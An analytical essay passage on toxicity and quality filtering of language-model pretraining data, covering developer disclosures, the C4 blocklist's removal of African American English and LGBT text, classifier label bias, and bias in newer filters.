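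Researchers knew least about Claude. Those who built Olmo's corpus wrote in *Dolma* (2024) that they knew "next to nothing" about Claude's pretraining data. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, reports that Anthropic used several cleaning and filtering methods to improve data quality for Claude 3, but this doesn't establish whether Anthropic removed abusive text. All of these models have since been replaced, so the table is better evidence of how little companies disclosed than of what they filter in 2026.

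Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a more recent and more specific account. Beam is an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens. Before pretraining, Reflection filtered out sexual content and some categories of personal data, and scrubbed sensitive personal information from the rest. The report also mentions filtering harmful content in general, but its section on safety filtering doesn't list abuse or weapons knowledge as categories, and it leaves harm-specific detection to future work.

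Reflection did most of its safety work in post-training. It trained one copy of the model for safety and another for other skills, then combined their behaviour. In Reflection's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

So Reflection clearly filtered more than Meta did for Llama 2, but the difference may be small for abusive text. Both companies also published their models' weights, so it matters how well the safety tuning survives further training. Even if light filtering did make Meta's safety tuning easier, Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to undo much of it.

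Better disclosure would help outsiders estimate how much harmful text a model was trained on. Maini and colleagues propose a standard report card for pretraining data, which would show how a sample of documents scores for safety and how often phrases from each category of harm appear per million tokens. Counting phrases would miss hatred expressed politely, but it would let outsiders compare the amount of overt abuse in two corpora.

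### Comparing released models

Meta's and Reflection's accounts of their filtering don't include a comparison model trained on unfiltered data. Comparing one company's model with another's is a poor substitute, because the models differ in many ways besides filtering.

Meta prompted several base models with ToxiGen statements and measured the share of toxic continuations. For Llama 2, the share was between 21% and 26%, depending on the model's size. This was no better than other models, and Meta speculated that light filtering might be the reason. But Falcon, whose developers had filtered web text with rules and a list of banned websites, scored 14.5% with seven billion parameters and 23.4% with 40 billion. Since two models from the same developer differed by about nine points, a difference that large between two companies' models can't be attributed to filtering.

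Model size can also change the results of safety training. When Reflection enlarged the copy it used for safety training from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the training setup the same, unnecessary refusals fell by 48.7%. Comparing Beam with a smaller model trained on different data therefore wouldn't separate the effects of size from those of data.

Developers' filtering choices are better evidence of what they consider worthwhile than of whether exposure to toxic text makes models easier to control, and even their reasons can be hard to infer. Meta had two reasons for light filtering that were unrelated to control, and either alone might have been enough. A company may also keep toxic text because filtering costs money and reduces the amount of training data.

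### Whose text a word list removes

C4, the corpus that Li and colleagues used as clean text, excludes every page with a word from a public list of "bad" words. The list was originally meant to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) rebuilt C4 without this step to see what the list had removed.

The blocklist removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but those pages held 21% of the text. They averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the rest. One likely reason is that a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word.

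Much of the discarded text was harmless. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the discarded pages by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law or politics. Among the identity terms they checked, words for sexual orientations were the most likely to get a page removed. They read a small sample of the removed pages containing these words and judged that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Some were about same-sex marriage.

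They also used a classifier to estimate which variety of English each page was written in.

| Most likely variety of English | Share of pages removed by the list |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, counted pages in the same two versions of C4 with the same dialect classifier. Their counts imply that the list removed 37% of pages in African American English, close to the earlier figure. But they found that the classifier is unreliable on web pages, probably because its developers trained it on tweets. Three native speakers checked a sample of the pages it had labelled as African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the pages without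 these features were lists of search terms or of rappers' names.

The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages that a classifier identified as African American English, and perhaps fewer than half of those pages contain it. Deas and colleagues also have some evidence that the list affects the dialect itself. All 17 grammatical features they searched for, such as leaving out "is" in "He at home", were less frequent in the filtered version.

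A word list does this because it matches words regardless of who is speaking or why. It treats a slur that a Black writer uses with friends like one used as an insult, and a page of sexual health advice like pornography. It also misses words with altered spellings or asterisks. The native speakers judged 29% of the remaining pages in African American English inappropriate for a model to imitate, often because of such words, although they agreed with each other only slightly on this.

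### How a classifier learns the wrong cue

Classifiers can take context into account, but they learn from labelled comments in which some harmless words are good predictors of abuse. Suppose that 50 comments in a training set mention gay people and 20 of these are abusive, compared with 50 of the 1,000 other comments. A simple classifier that checks only for the word "gay" would give comments containing it a score of 0.4 and all others a score of 0.05. A filter that removes everything above 0.2 would then discard 30 harmless comments about gay people and keep 50 abusive comments on other subjects. Real classifiers use many more cues, but the word "gay" can still raise the score of a harmless sentence.

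Xu and colleagues identify two sources of such misleading patterns. First, much real abuse targets minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. Second, people who label comments are often unfamiliar with African American English and mistake harmless sentences for abuse. Because these labels are wrong, even a classifier that reproduced every label perfectly would be biased.

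To test the effect of detoxifying a model with these labels, Xu and colleagues applied DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and output filtering to GPT-2 Medium, using labelled comments from Jigsaw. They measured perplexity on harmless tweets for the methods that change the model's predictions. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities.

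To test the effect of dialect separately, they used pairs of tweets with the same meaning in the two varieties of English. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the African American version. As GeDi was applied more strongly, the ratio rose to almost 400. That figure probably comes from a badly damaged model, since GeDi's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite. The steady increase is more informative because it suggests that stronger detoxification does more damage to the model's handling of the dialect.

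Crowd workers also saw the difference in the generated text when they compared continuations from the detoxified models with those from plain GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each variety of English. All four methods reduced toxicity, but text quality was lower after prompts in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often after these prompts as after white-aligned ones.

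GPT-2 is a small, old model, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But the cause isn't specific to GPT-2, and Xu and colleagues expect similar effects from any method that relies on the same labels. Including harmful text in pretraining wouldn't avoid this problem, because the developer still needs labels to steer or fine-tune the model afterwards. It does make mistakes easier to correct. A developer with better labels can make a new steering vector with fairly little compute, but can only make up for text that a biased filter removed by training the model on it.

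### Newer filters

Most newer filters have the same bias. Deas and colleagues ran 16 automated filters, which select text by language, toxicity or quality, on web pages in African American English and white-aligned English. Thirteen were more likely to remove the pages in African American English. The dialect's share of documents in current corpora ranges from 0.18% in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational text.

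Filters may not be the main reason for these low shares. When Deas and colleagues tested the 16 filters on text from known sources, 11 favoured transcripts of natural speech over song lyrics and tweets. But such transcripts are rare online, so a corpus built from web pages would contain few of them even without filtering.

Stranisci and Hardmeier studied which people are mentioned in the text that filters remove. They collected web sentences that mention someone with an entry in Wikidata, an online database, and ran several filters on them. "Postcolonial" here includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

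| Mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Postcolonial men | Postcolonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Olmo's classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Perspective API | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |

The first three filters removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, while the Perspective API treated them almost equally. Part of the gap comes from the filters working as intended. Among Western women, the occupation the filters removed most often was pornographic actor. The test covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so it doesn't show how filters treat text about women in general.

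The filters also differed in which sentences they flagged as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Olmo's classifier flagged, so two developers who both report removing toxic text may have removed mostly different sentences. This is another reason their models are hard to compare.

Quality filters remove much more text than toxicity filters, and they can make a corpus more toxic. Stranisci and Hardmeier trained a quality filter to prefer text that resembles Wikipedia. It kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. A version based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the flagged ones. These results fit Longpre and colleagues' finding that filtering for quality made models generate more toxic text.

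Quality filters can also discard valuable text unrelated to harm. Reflection tested a standard set of rules on the mathematics, code and science pages it had selected for Beam. The rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each subject, about 1.8 trillion tokens in all. Reflection avoided this loss by first sorting pages by subject and then writing separate rules for each.

The same approach might help with dialects, if developers could identify them reliably. Meta was right to worry that filtering can erase some groups from training data, but that is a reason to build better filters and only a weak reason to keep abusive text. Much of what these filters wrongly remove is ordinary writing, such as health advice or a post in African American English. Restoring it would make a corpus more representative without adding much of the toxic text that the argument for exposure depends on.
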